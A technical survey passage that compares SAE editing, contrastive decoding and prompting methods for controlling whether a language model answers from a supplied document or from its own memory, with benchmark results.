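A layer ranks highly if this score separates the two behaviours on held-out examples. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random example of the first behaviour scores higher than a random example of the second. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

For Llama 3 8B, REAL selected layers 5, 11 and 12 in addition to SpARE's layers 13 to 16. Applying SpARE's edit to all seven gave these results:

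| Test and direction | SpARE | SpARE's edit with REAL's layers |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, document | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| NQ-Swap, memory | 47.5 | 49.3 |
| MacNoise, document | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| MacNoise, memory | 30.7 | 32.6 |

The gains are 0.6 to 2.5 points, and most are not much larger than the reported variation. They also require SAEs for three more layers and about 3,000 training examples per test. The layer scores are erratic. AUC drops from 0.89 at layer 6 to 0.56 at layer 7, even though the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next. At layer 20, AUC is only 0.15. The scores may partly reflect how well each autoencoder was trained.

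REAL and KPI also give different results for which layers matter in Llama 3 8B. KPI's key layer is layer 18, and most of its features are in layers 17 and 18, but REAL gives those two layers an AUC of only 0.72 and 0.74. The methods measure different things, since REAL identifies layers where the two behaviours are easy to tell apart and KPI identifies features that change the answer.

### Models without suitable SAEs

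SpARE requires trained SAEs, so Zhao and colleagues' description of it as training-free holds only if someone has already trained them. No public SAEs existed for Llama 2 7B, so they trained their own on 10 billion tokens. Each layer took about 300 A100 hours, or about 1,200 hours for the four layers they edited. The SAEs have other uses, which makes the compute easier to justify, but a steering vector would take far less compute for an operator who only wants to control which source the model uses.

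KPI has a stricter requirement, because it needs SAEs for several consecutive layers to trace interactions. Zhang and colleagues found no suitable set for models with 70 billion parameters or more. More sets are becoming available for smaller models. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven models. The largest are a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion, which uses only part of its network for each token. However, all but one of its sets come from base models, and most RAG systems use chat versions.

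There are still few published SAEs for larger models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes some for Llama 3.1 70B, but only for layer 40 of 80. By default, they have 32,768 features, which is four times the length of the activation, compared with 32 times in the SAEs that SpARE used for Llama. They were trained on 5 million tokens, about 1/2,000 of what Zhao and colleagues used for a model a tenth of the size.

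## Comparing predictions with and without the document

An operator who has no suitable SAE or doesn't want to modify activations can still change how the next token is chosen from the model's logits. This usually means running the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without, and favouring the tokens that score higher with the document. The method requires no training or choice of layer, but it does need the logits, which some commercial interfaces withhold and others show only for the top few tokens.

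### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced the basic method, context-aware decoding (CAD). It starts from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the document makes a token y:

PMI(y) = log [P(y | document, question) / P(y | question)]

Both probabilities also depend on the tokens written so far. CAD takes the ordinary probability and multiplies it by the ratio inside the logarithm, raised to a power α:

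new P(y) ∝ P(y | document, question) × [P(y | document, question) / P(y | question)]^α

Taking logarithms gives

log new P(y) = (1 + α) log P(y | document, question) − α log P(y | question) + constant

A log-probability is a logit minus a number that is the same for every token. Those numbers therefore join the constant, which disappears when softmax, the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities, makes everything sum to one. This leaves

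new P = softmax[(1 + α) · logit(with document) − α · logit(without document)]

Setting α to zero gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the document more weight.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question asks how many times Argentina has won. LLaMA answers "Two", which was correct until 2022. Suppose that the logits are as follows:

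| Token | With document | Without document | CAD with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| "Two" | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0 |

If these were the only two tokens, "Three" would have a probability of 38% under ordinary decoding and 82% under CAD. Adding the document shifts the gap between them by 2 points in favour of "Three", but "Two" still scores higher. CAD adds α times that shift again, so "Three" scores higher at any α above 0.25.

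### Deleting the document

Negative values of α push the model toward its memory. At α = −1 the formula becomes

softmax[0 · logit(with document) + 1 · logit(without document)]

This is equivalent to running the model without the document. An operator who wants memorised answers can therefore leave the document out, which takes one run of the model instead of two. Any more elaborate method for steering toward memory has to beat this baseline.

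In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a document in the prompt influences a model's answers. They write the CAD formula with τ = 1 + α, so that τ is 0 without the document, 1 under ordinary decoding and 2 under CAD at its usual strength. For each model, they selected questions it answers correctly from memory and paired them with false passages. Under ordinary decoding, adding the passage reduced the share of true answers from 92% to 4.5% for Llama 3 8B, from 74% to 1.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 72% to 5.3% for Mistral 7B.

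Intermediate settings are a poor compromise. At τ = 0.75, Llama 3 8B's score on these questions had already fallen to 18%. On questions where its memory was wrong and the passage right, raising τ from 0 to 0.75 increased its score from 2% to 71%. A fixed setting that corrects wrong memories therefore also makes the model follow most of the wrong documents.

Deleting the document also removes any useful information missing from the model's memory, a drawback that steering might avoid. A steered model could in principle override one false claim and still use the rest of the document. Tests that score a single fact cannot show this advantage.

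### Early gains and over-correction

The first results for CAD were large. These are exact-match scores from 2023, in per cent, with α = 1:

| Model | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions, unaltered | Memo Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

LLaMA 30B, a base model, gained 10 points even on unaltered passages, so some of its improvement on NQ-Swap probably came from getting it to answer from a passage at all. FLAN-T5, which is instruction-trained, gained only 4 points on altered passages and lost 3 on unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to Natural Questions being in FLAN-T5's training data. The chat models in current RAG systems are also instruction-trained, so LLaMA's fourfold improvement is mainly of historical interest.

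CAD can also cause errors when the document and the model's memory agree. Suppose both support "Two", which has a logit of 4.0 with the document and 3.5 without it, while an irrelevant token has logits of 3.0 and 0.0. Ordinary decoding chooses "Two". CAD with α = 1 chooses the irrelevant token, scoring it 6.0 against 4.5 for "Two", because the document raised the irrelevant token's logit by more.

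*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in real passages. On Natural Questions items without a conflict, CAD lowered exact match from 73.1% to 67.5% in Llama 2 13B and from 52.2% to 35.7% in FLAN-T5 3B. On items with a conflict, it raised Llama 2's score by only 2 points and again lowered FLAN-T5's.

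Jiang and colleagues found that the damage at τ = 2 differed between models. Llama 3 8B often failed to stop. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids, although it had answered just "Sudan" at a weaker setting. Qwen2.5 7B stopped too soon and shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". Mistral 7B sometimes wrote rows of underscores or scraps of web boilerplate. Exact match overstates the problem with Llama's long replies because it marks them wrong even when they contain the right answer.

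Studies disagree about whether CAD works even on the cases it was designed for. Jiang and colleagues found that CAD cut Llama 3 8B's exact match from 59.5% to 21.8% when the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right. *AdaCAD* reports that CAD raised the same model's score on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 77.9%. The two studies used different questions, and they may also have used different prompts and handled long replies differently. The results are so far apart that a CAD score from one paper is little help in judging a rival method tested in another.

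### Setting the strength token by token

Several later methods try to apply the contrast only where there is a conflict. They differ in how they detect one.

COIECD, the method of Yuan and colleagues, sorts the vocabulary into conflicting and non-conflicting tokens at each step. It starts from how surprising a token is given the document, −log P(y | document, question), and subtracts the entropy of the prediction without the document. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over different tokens. COIECD normalises the results and treats tokens outside a certain band as conflicting. If g is the token's PMI, the new scores are

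conflicting tokens: log P(with document) + α g

other tokens: log P(without document) + α g

Yuan and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the second line equal log P(with document). The full CAD adjustment therefore applies only to the conflicting tokens, and the other tokens keep their ordinary scores.

The band depends only on the predictions with the document. The entropy is the same number for every token, so it cancels when the published formula normalises the results. At the published setting, the rule applies CAD to the leading tokens if at least one rival has more than a quarter of the top token's probability. Otherwise, it does not apply CAD to the top token. In the World Cup example, "Three" has 38% and "Two" has 62%, so both get CAD scores, and "Three" ends up with the higher one.

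This made COIECD much safer than CAD on items without a conflict, where it kept Llama 2 13B at 72.4% and FLAN-T5 3B at 52.4%. On fully altered passages, Llama 2 scored 68.3% with COIECD, 68.8% with CAD and 61.7% with ordinary decoding, so COIECD achieved almost all of CAD's improvement.

AdaCAD replaces the fixed α with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common, so the contrast is weaker when the document and the model's memory agree more closely. For long outputs such as summaries, the method keeps α at 0.3 or above because the divergence tends to be low in the opening words.

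A weaker contrast can miss real conflicts, however. In the World Cup example the divergence is only about 0.10, less than the 0.25 needed to change the answer, and AdaCAD would still say "Two". The exact-match scores that *AdaCAD* reports for Llama 3 8B show the same trade:

| Method | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| CAD | 77.9 | 40.2 | 49.1 |
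| COIECD | 51.2 | 83.1 | 58.6 |
| AdaCAD | 62.3 | 82.5 | 62.5 |

AdaCAD gets about half of CAD's gain on NQ-Swap. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with ordinary passages, AdaCAD loses 3 points, while CAD loses 45.

CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), looks at whether the document makes the model more or less confident:

confidence gain = entropy without document − entropy with document

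If the gain is negative, CK-PLUG takes this as a sign of conflict and replaces the token scores with

a · log P(without document) + (1 − a) · PMI

The method changes the prediction only when the document raises the prediction's entropy. The operator sets a parameter, a, between 0 and 1. At 1, the score comes from memory alone. At 0.5, the tokens rank in the same order as in ordinary decoding, and at 0, the score depends only on the document's influence. In the World Cup example, the document raises the entropy from 0.39 to 0.96 bits, so the method intervenes, and "Three" scores highest whenever a is below 0.44.

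On Natural Questions with altered passages, Llama 3 8B's M_R was 43.5% without intervention, 9.9% with CK-PLUG's dial at the document end, and 71.9% at the memory end. Even at the memory end, 22.5% of responses contained the document's answer. Deleting the document would probably have removed nearly all of these, but CK-PLUG acts only where the document lowers the model's confidence. A false passage that makes the model equally confident in a different answer would not trigger it.

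CK-PLUG can also set the value of a automatically, by giving more weight to whichever prediction has the lower entropy. In the World Cup example, this sets a to 0.71 and keeps the outdated answer "Two". On six ordinary retrieval tasks, most of the gains from this automatic mode were under 2 points. A newer variant, described in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026), predicts conflicts from the model's attention patterns and applies a stronger contrast when the conflict is more severe.

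### Borrowing the contrast from two small models

CAD depends on the document having some effect on the model's logits. If a large model holds so firmly to its memory that its predictions barely move, there is little for CAD to amplify. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, therefore take the contrast from two smaller models. They fine-tune one to answer from the context and the other to answer from its own memory, each on 7,568 examples. All three models then read the same prompt, including the document, and the method (CSKS) adds the small models' difference to the large model's scores:

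new P = softmax[large + α (small, follows context − small, follows memory)]

They tested it on two-choice questions that set the document's answer against the memorised one. Their sensitivity score is the share of questions on which the model picks the document's answer, with more weight on harder items, such as blatant falsehoods and claims about famous subjects. These are the results on questions drawn from the MuSiQue collection:

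| Method | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Prompting | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| CAD | 37.0 | 67.7 |
| COIECD | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| CSKS, only one small model tuned | 54.0 | 72.5 |
| CSKS | 66.7 | 89.3 |

CAD didn't help Llama 3 70B but worked well on Qwen2.5 72B, so size alone doesn't explain why it failed on Llama. Shi and colleagues had found that CAD's benefit on conflict tests grew with size in the older OPT models.

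Negative values of α also work, and at −2 the score fell by 15.9 points for Llama and 32.8 for Qwen. The side effects were moderate. On eight MMLU subjects, Qwen's accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 83.1% at α = 2 and to 85.0% at α = −2. Models with 3 billion parameters steered Qwen about as well as models with 7 billion.

CSKS leaves the large model's weights unchanged, but it requires tuning two other models and running them at every token. It needs very little access to the large model. Wang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interface revealed log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, and raised the model's accuracy at choosing the document's answer from 51.2% to 93.5%. This probably depended on the two-choice format, in which both possible answers are likely to be among the top five tokens. In a free-text reply, the first word of the document's answer may not be among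 them.

### Raising the words that occur in the document

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, do without the subtraction. Their method, published in April 2026, borrows an idea from text watermarking, which marks a model's output by slightly raising the logits of a chosen set of tokens. Here the set consists of the tokens that appear in the source document. There are three versions:

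- The static version adds the same bonus to every token in the document.
- The context-aware version scales the bonus by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the document.
- The token-aware version also gives a larger bonus to tokens that the model is attending to and tokens whose meaning is close to the rest of the document.

The method works better for summaries than for questions whose passages conflict with the model's memory. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the context-aware version with Llama 3 8B scored 66.9 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, compared with 45.8 for CAD. On questions whose passages agree with the model's memory, the token-aware version reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for CAD. On NQ-Swap, where the passages conflict with memory, the static version scored 34.9%, compared with 58.5%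 for CAD and 86.5% for AdaCAD.

This is probably because every word in the passage gets the bonus, so it does little to single out the answer, and because the static bonus stays the same size however strongly the model's memory supports another word. CAD, by contrast, subtracts more from a token the more strongly memory supports it.

The comparison's main results leave out ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of the methods helped. COIECD scored 6.3% on NQ-Swap with Llama 3 8B, where *AdaCAD* reports 51.2%, which suggests a problem with at least one baseline. The context-aware and static versions scored within about a tenth of a point of each other on both question-answering tests, so the divergence adds little there. The static version needs less computation because it runs the model only once per token. The efficiency estimates from Zhang, Ye and colleagues don't reflect this,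 since they put CAD's extra computation at about 0.001% of a normal step, too little to include its second run.

### The same methods measured on six newer models

The fairest comparison of these decoders comes from Lee and colleagues, who in October 2026 tuned each method on the same development questions and ran it on the same six chat models. CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD work as described above. The other existing methods are:

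- No-Worse CAD uses the CAD score only when neither the prediction with the document nor the one without it is confident enough.
- Random-passage contrast subtracts the prediction made with another question's passage.
- Instructive decoding subtracts the prediction made under an instruction to ignore the passage.
- The strict prompt tells the model to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model knows. Strict CAD applies CAD to that prompt.

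The last row is Accept-or-Repair, the paper's method. Scores are F1, except for FaithEval, which uses accuracy. NQ-Swap and FaithEval have counterfactual passages, and the other three tests have ordinary ones. "Mean" averages the two groups, and "Cost" is the number of tokens processed relative to plain sampling.

| Method | Average, counterfactual | NQ-Swap | FaithEval | Average, ordinary | NQ, unaltered | SQuAD | HotpotQA | Mean | Cost |
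|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 1.00 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 62.4 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 60.8 | 70.3 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 74.8 | 75.6 | 85.5 | 63.2 | 69.1 | 1.18 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 62.2 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 | 70.4 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 57.3 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 76.0 | 84.5 | 63.7 | 67.7 | 1.18 |
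| Random-passage contrast | 66.1 | 61.0 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 85.3 | 62.5 | 70.2 | 2.00 |
| Instructive decoding | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 85.6 | 63.6 | 70.4 | 2.01 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 60.3 | 64.8 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 63.1 | 68.6 | 1.03 |
| Strict CAD | 69.9 | 64.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 84.1 | 58.3 | 70.5 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 65.2 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 87.5 | 65.2 | 74.9 | 1.71 |

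CAD gains 7.8 points on counterfactual passages and loses 2.1 on ordinary ones. The strict prompt gains 2.2 points on counterfactual passages and loses none on ordinary ones. Combining the two gives the largest counterfactual gain among the existing methods, but also the largest loss on ordinary passages. CAD processes only 18% more tokens than plain sampling because its second prompt leaves out the passage, which is usually the longest part.

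COIECD's scores are almost the same as CAD's because Lee and colleagues selected a strength of 2, at which COIECD's formula gives "non-conflicting" tokens exactly the CAD score for α = 1. At Yuan and colleagues' original strength of 1, COIECD gained only 1.9 points on counterfactual passages and 0.2 on ordinary ones.

Turning CAD down may be the easiest improvement. These are its gains over plain sampling at four strengths:

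| α | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

At α = 0.5, plain CAD keeps three quarters of its benefit and does almost no harm to ordinary answers. Averaged over the two groups, it outperforms AdaCAD at all four scales tried. AdaCAD never gained more than 3.7 points on counterfactual passages. The adaptive methods were a response to the damage at α = 1, but in these models a smaller fixed α avoids most of that damage.

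### Repairing only the answers that need it

Lee and colleagues traced CAD's losses to answers that were already in the passage. On ordinary passages, CAD turned 12.2% of the correct initial answers into errors, while simply sampling a second time spoiled 2.7%. Their method therefore checks each answer before changing it:

1. **Accept.** Sample an answer from the ordinary prompt. If the same words occur in the passage, return it.
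2. **Repair.** Otherwise, generate a new answer with CAD, and return it if its words occur in the passage. If they don't, try once more with instructive decoding.
3. **Veto.** Sample one answer without the passage, and reject any repair that repeats it when the passage favours a different answer.

If neither repair passes, the method returns the first one that wasn't vetoed, or the initial answer if both were. On multiple-choice questions, an answer passes the check only if the passage contains the text of the chosen option and no other. For these questions, the veto compares how many of each option's words appear in the passage, and blocks the letter the model would choose from memory when another option matches better.

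In one altered passage, Neal Dahlen voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2*. Llama 3.1 8B first answered with the real actor, Jay Baruchel, whose name is not in the passage. CAD also gave Baruchel, but instructive decoding then gave "Neal Dahlen". Given an unaltered passage about basketball, Qwen3 8B correctly answered that a winning streak lasted 111 games. CAD would have changed this to "two", the number of streaks the passage mentions, but the method accepted 111 without running CAD.

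Accept-or-Repair beat plain sampling by 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones. On ordinary passages, it changed only 4 of 24,639 initial answers from right to wrong. It uses 1.71 times as many tokens as sampling, and more than CAD, because each repair processes the passage again. Response time can increase less than token use, since most ordinary answers need no repair. On ordinary free-form questions with Qwen3 8B, Accept-or-Repair took 1.30 times as long as sampling, and CAD took 1.32 times as long.

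Much of the lead comes from FaithEval. On NQ-Swap the method is only half a point ahead of strict CAD, though strict CAD does far worse on ordinary passages. On FaithEval, plain sampling with only the veto reached 74.5%, slightly more than CAD, so comparing the options with the passage word by word accounts for much of the result. The gain on ordinary passages may also come mostly from wording. When Qwen2.5 32B graded the answers, allowing for paraphrase, that gain shrank to 0.3 points.

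The check is useful even without contrastive decoding. When Lee and colleagues replaced both repairs with new samples under the strict prompt, the mean fell to 71.9, still above every other method in the table. This version needs no logits, so it would also work with a model that returns only text.

The method relies on short answers that appear word for word in the passage. A version for one-sentence answers gained 8.4 points on NQ-Swap and 0.7 on ordinary passages. A long answer that paraphrases or combines several statements would need a different check. Lee and colleagues tried asking the model whether the passage supported its answer, and using a separate model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, but both checks often accepted memorised answers.

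The check also looks more reliable on NQ-Swap than it would be on many real pages, because the dataset's altered passages almost never contain the memorised answer. An article about Brian Niccol's appointment at Starbucks, by contrast, will probably also name the previous chief executive. If the model gave the old name, it would pass the check, and the method would return the outdated answer without attempting a repair.

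## Telling the model to rely on the document

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest of these methods to try, since it needs no access to activations or logits and no second run of the model. So far it has appeared only as a baseline, usually a weak one. In the comparison of six small chat models, a strict instruction improved results on counterfactual passages far less than context-aware decoding did. An operator can also change how the question refers to the document and any worked examples that come before it, and both matter.

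### The wording of the prompts

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compared five versions:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Base | [passage] [question]? |
| Attributed | [passage] [question] based on the given text? |
| Instruction | Read the given information and answer the corresponding question. [passage] [question]? |
| Opinion | Bob said, "[passage]" [question] in Bob's opinion? |
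| Opinion and instruction | The instruction above, then: Bob said, "[passage]" [question] in Bob's opinion based on the given text? |

A language model wrote several candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on development questions. That instruction is milder than later ones, such as the prompt in Jeripity Venkata (2026), *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, which begins "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and then forbids using prior knowledge.

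In the opinion version, the question is about Bob's view rather than the facts. For example, the passage credits John Williams with the score for *Titanic*, while the model learned in training that James Horner wrote it. Williams is the wrong answer to who wrote the score, but the right answer to who wrote it in Bob's opinion. The model can therefore give the document's answer without contradicting anything it learned.

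Both halves of the prompt are probably necessary. Shih and colleagues found that models follow a claim less often when the prompt presents it as an unverified rumour, so attributing the passage to Bob and then asking a plain question of fact could easily make the model rely on the passage less.

With the opinion prompt, the model's reply reports a source's claim. If the system displays only "John Williams", the user will read it as a statement about the film, which is false even though the reply correctly reports the article. An operator who uses this prompt should restore the attribution, for example by adding "according to the supplied article".

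### Worked examples

A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are solved examples with a passage, a question and an answer. In ordinary demonstrations, the passage agrees with common knowledge, so a model could answer from memory. Counterfactual demonstrations alter the passage and change the answer to match, so a model can only get the answer by reading the passage.

Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. They used Natural Questions items with swapped names and kept only those the model could answer without a passage. Each prompt contained up to 16 demonstrations, chosen for their similarity to the question. Each cell gives the percentage of responses with the document's answer, then the percentage with the memorised one.

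| Prompt | No demonstrations | Ordinary demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.0 / 32.1 | 43.3 / 49.4 | 86.9 / 6.5 |
| Attributed | 71.9 / 14.4 | 54.1 / 37.7 | 89.1 / 4.6 |
| Instruction | 74.2 / 16.0 | 54.6 / 37.7 | 86.2 / 6.3 |
| Opinion | 79.4 / 9.8 | 60.6 / 28.7 | 90.1 / 3.7 |
| Opinion and instruction | 79.1 / 7.9 | 64.7 / 26.8 | 90.9 / 2.8 |

Counterfactual demonstrations had a larger effect than any wording, and once they were in the prompt, the wording made little difference. Ordinary demonstrations pushed the model toward its memory, but exact match doesn't show this. Adding them to the base prompt raised exact match from 6.2% to 35.1% because the examples taught the model to answer briefly. The ordinary demonstrations in the SpARE experiments may also have made the unsteered model rely less on the document.

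Demonstrations also worked where instructions helped only slightly. On a second task, Llama 2 7B had to identify the relation between two people or organisations in a text. It gave the document's answer 15.3% of the time with the base prompt and 21.6% with the opinion and instruction prompt, but 76.3% with counterfactual demonstrations alone. However, demonstrations make every prompt longer, and choosing similar ones requires a labelled collection. They also may not suit every set of passages, since the worked examples lowered scores on MacNoise.

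These prompts did little harm to accuracy on unaltered passages. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer 92.1% of the time with the base prompt, 90.5% with the opinion and instruction prompt, and 92.7% when that prompt also had counterfactual demonstrations.

The same prompts also made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose "I don't know" when a document lacked the answer. On a small set of news questions that included this option, its accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 30.6% to 87.8% with the opinion and instruction prompt, and it still got every answerable question right. Llama 2 7B was worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. With that prompt and three demonstrations, it chose "I don't know" for 91.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on answerable ones was only 43.5%, compared with 88.7% without demonstrations.

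### Whether newer models obey

Recent models follow a short false claim almost every time, with or without an instruction to rely on it. Jeripity Venkata took questions from PopQA, a collection built from Wikidata facts, and put one sentence containing a wrong answer before each. With no instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. On a subset of 100 questions, both models gave the wrong answer every time when told to use only the document, and so did DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

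In a second paper, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata gave a similar instruction to eight model configurations, three with built-in reasoning switched on. They complied 95% to 99% of the time, and no configuration ever gave the true answer instead.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The models could answer only 40% to 62% of the full question set without a document, so in many cases they had no memory to override. The 100% figure also seems to exclude replies that matched neither answer, since the paper mentions rates as low as 91% for some groups of questions.

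Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, set a harder test. They identified answers that each model consistently endorsed, then wrote passages that agreed with those answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. In one absurd passage, a dance party made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The prompt told the model to use only the passage, explain its reasoning and choose one of four options. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. The absurdity probably explains part of the gap, but the format may also matter, because the options included the model's own answer.

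The reverse instruction, to ignore the document, gives less consistent results. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the share of answers that followed the false sentence fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 did much worse in experiments by Sun and colleagues than GPT-5.5 did in these. When told to answer from its own belief, it was 89.2% accurate with agreeing passages and 33.7% accurate with plausible contradictions. Many of the questions came from collections in which more than one answer is defensible, so the model's beliefs may have been weak. Deleting the document is a more reliable way to get a memorised answer.

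A translation experiment found the same asymmetry between the two instructions. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models false dictionary entries for familiar Mandarin words, such as one that defined the word for "programmer" as "apple". With the entry alone, 82.0% of translations used the false meaning. Telling the models to use the entry even if it conflicted with standard Mandarin raised this only to 84.5%, while telling them to ignore it lowered the figure to 59.7%. Seven of the nine models still used the false meaning most of the time when told to ignore the entry.

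Reasoning made GPT-5.5 better at ignoring the entries, but it pushed both Qwen3 models toward using them nearly every time.

### How much the wording matters

Instructions to follow the document have more room to help on ConFiQA, where the passages make false claims about famous subjects. These are the percentages of document answers on its single-fact questions:

| Model | Starting prompt | Attributed | Opinion and instruction | Measured by |
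|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 72.0 | 77.3 | Bi and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B (v0.2) | 39.3 | 44.4 | 60.3 | Bi and colleagues |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 38.3 | 58.0 | Bi and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 25.7 | 32.7 | Bi and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B (v0.3) | 58.9 | – | 66.3 | Anand and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.3 | – | 64.0 | Anand and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 | – | 70.4 | Anand and colleagues |

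Anand and colleagues' starting prompt already tells the model to answer "according to the given context". Their second prompt keeps that instruction and adds only the framing of the text as Bob's opinion, so that framing accounts for the whole gain in the last three rows.

A prompt that works on one model can fail on a closely related one. Bi and colleagues report that asking Llama 3 8B for an answer based on the text lowered the share of document answers by 10 points. The opinion and instruction prompt reduced memorised answers from 44.3% to 30.3%, but document answers also fell slightly, and the share of replies that matched neither the document nor the memorised answer rose from 20% to 37%.

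*Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (Ho, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested ten phrasings of the instruction to rely on the document, including direct commands, role-play and hypothetical framings, on three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers tested each model only on false passages it had resisted without an instruction. The best phrasing made Gemma 2 9B follow 99.4% of them. "Based on the context" ranked last for Gemma but fifth for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers chose the best phrasing after seeing the test scores, so an operator who had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

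More forceful wording does not reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on" with "You MUST strictly and exclusively use" and a neutral version between them. The forceful version raised Mistral 7B's score from 45.7% to 49.5% and lowered OLMo 2 7B's from 45.2% to 30.8%, averaged over tasks that called for the passage, the model's memory or both. When Mistral was supposed to follow a passage that plausibly contradicted its memory, the forceful version did about 4 points worse than the weak one. In the same study, repeating the passage helped the models follow it.

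The document's wording also matters. When Wu and colleagues changed "means" to "may mean" in their dictionary entries, use of the false meaning fell from 75.1% to 57.3% on average. The drop was larger when the rest of the sentence supported the usual meaning, so the hedge seems to have made the models rely more on other evidence. A model may likewise follow a confident memory over a retrieved page that hedges its claims, even when the page is right. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also found that phrasing had large effects in open models but could not identify which linguistic features were responsible.

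Earlier turns of a conversation can also weaken the document's influence. Jeripity Venkata put the model's own answer in a previous turn, then introduced the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 84.0% of the time, down from 98.4%, and DeepSeek V3 dropped from 96% to 53%. Some of this decline may come from announcing the disagreement, but telling GPT-5.5 within a single message what it had said earlier had almost no effect.

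### Whether the model says the document is wrong

A model can follow a document and still warn the user about it. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) measured how often five recent models do this. They wrote false but credible documents on health, economics and psychology, using questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They also included two existing conflict tests. The models had to choose an option and justify it in two to four sentences.

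Only about a third of the justifications mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's memory. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. The models were most likely to follow the documents on psychology, where they were also least likely to flag a conflict, so warnings were rarest where users most needed them. In every model, answers that came with a warning were usually the memorised ones, and most answers that followed the document came without a warning.

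Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their hidden reasoning than in their visible justifications, while Claude mentioned it more often in its visible justifications. When Luo and colleagues tested realistic requests, such as drafting a public leaflet from a false document, Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error.

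These prompts did not tell the models to use only the document. That instruction could plausibly make warnings rarer, but none of these studies measures its effect on them in recent models. Llama 3.1 8B did sometimes object when given the plain instruction from Anand and colleagues, as in its reply about the *Titanic* score.

When a model follows a document that is wrong, its answer can look more trustworthy than it is. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), a model working from edited passages wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two of the passages. The citations were accurate, so a user who checked them would find the false date in both passages.

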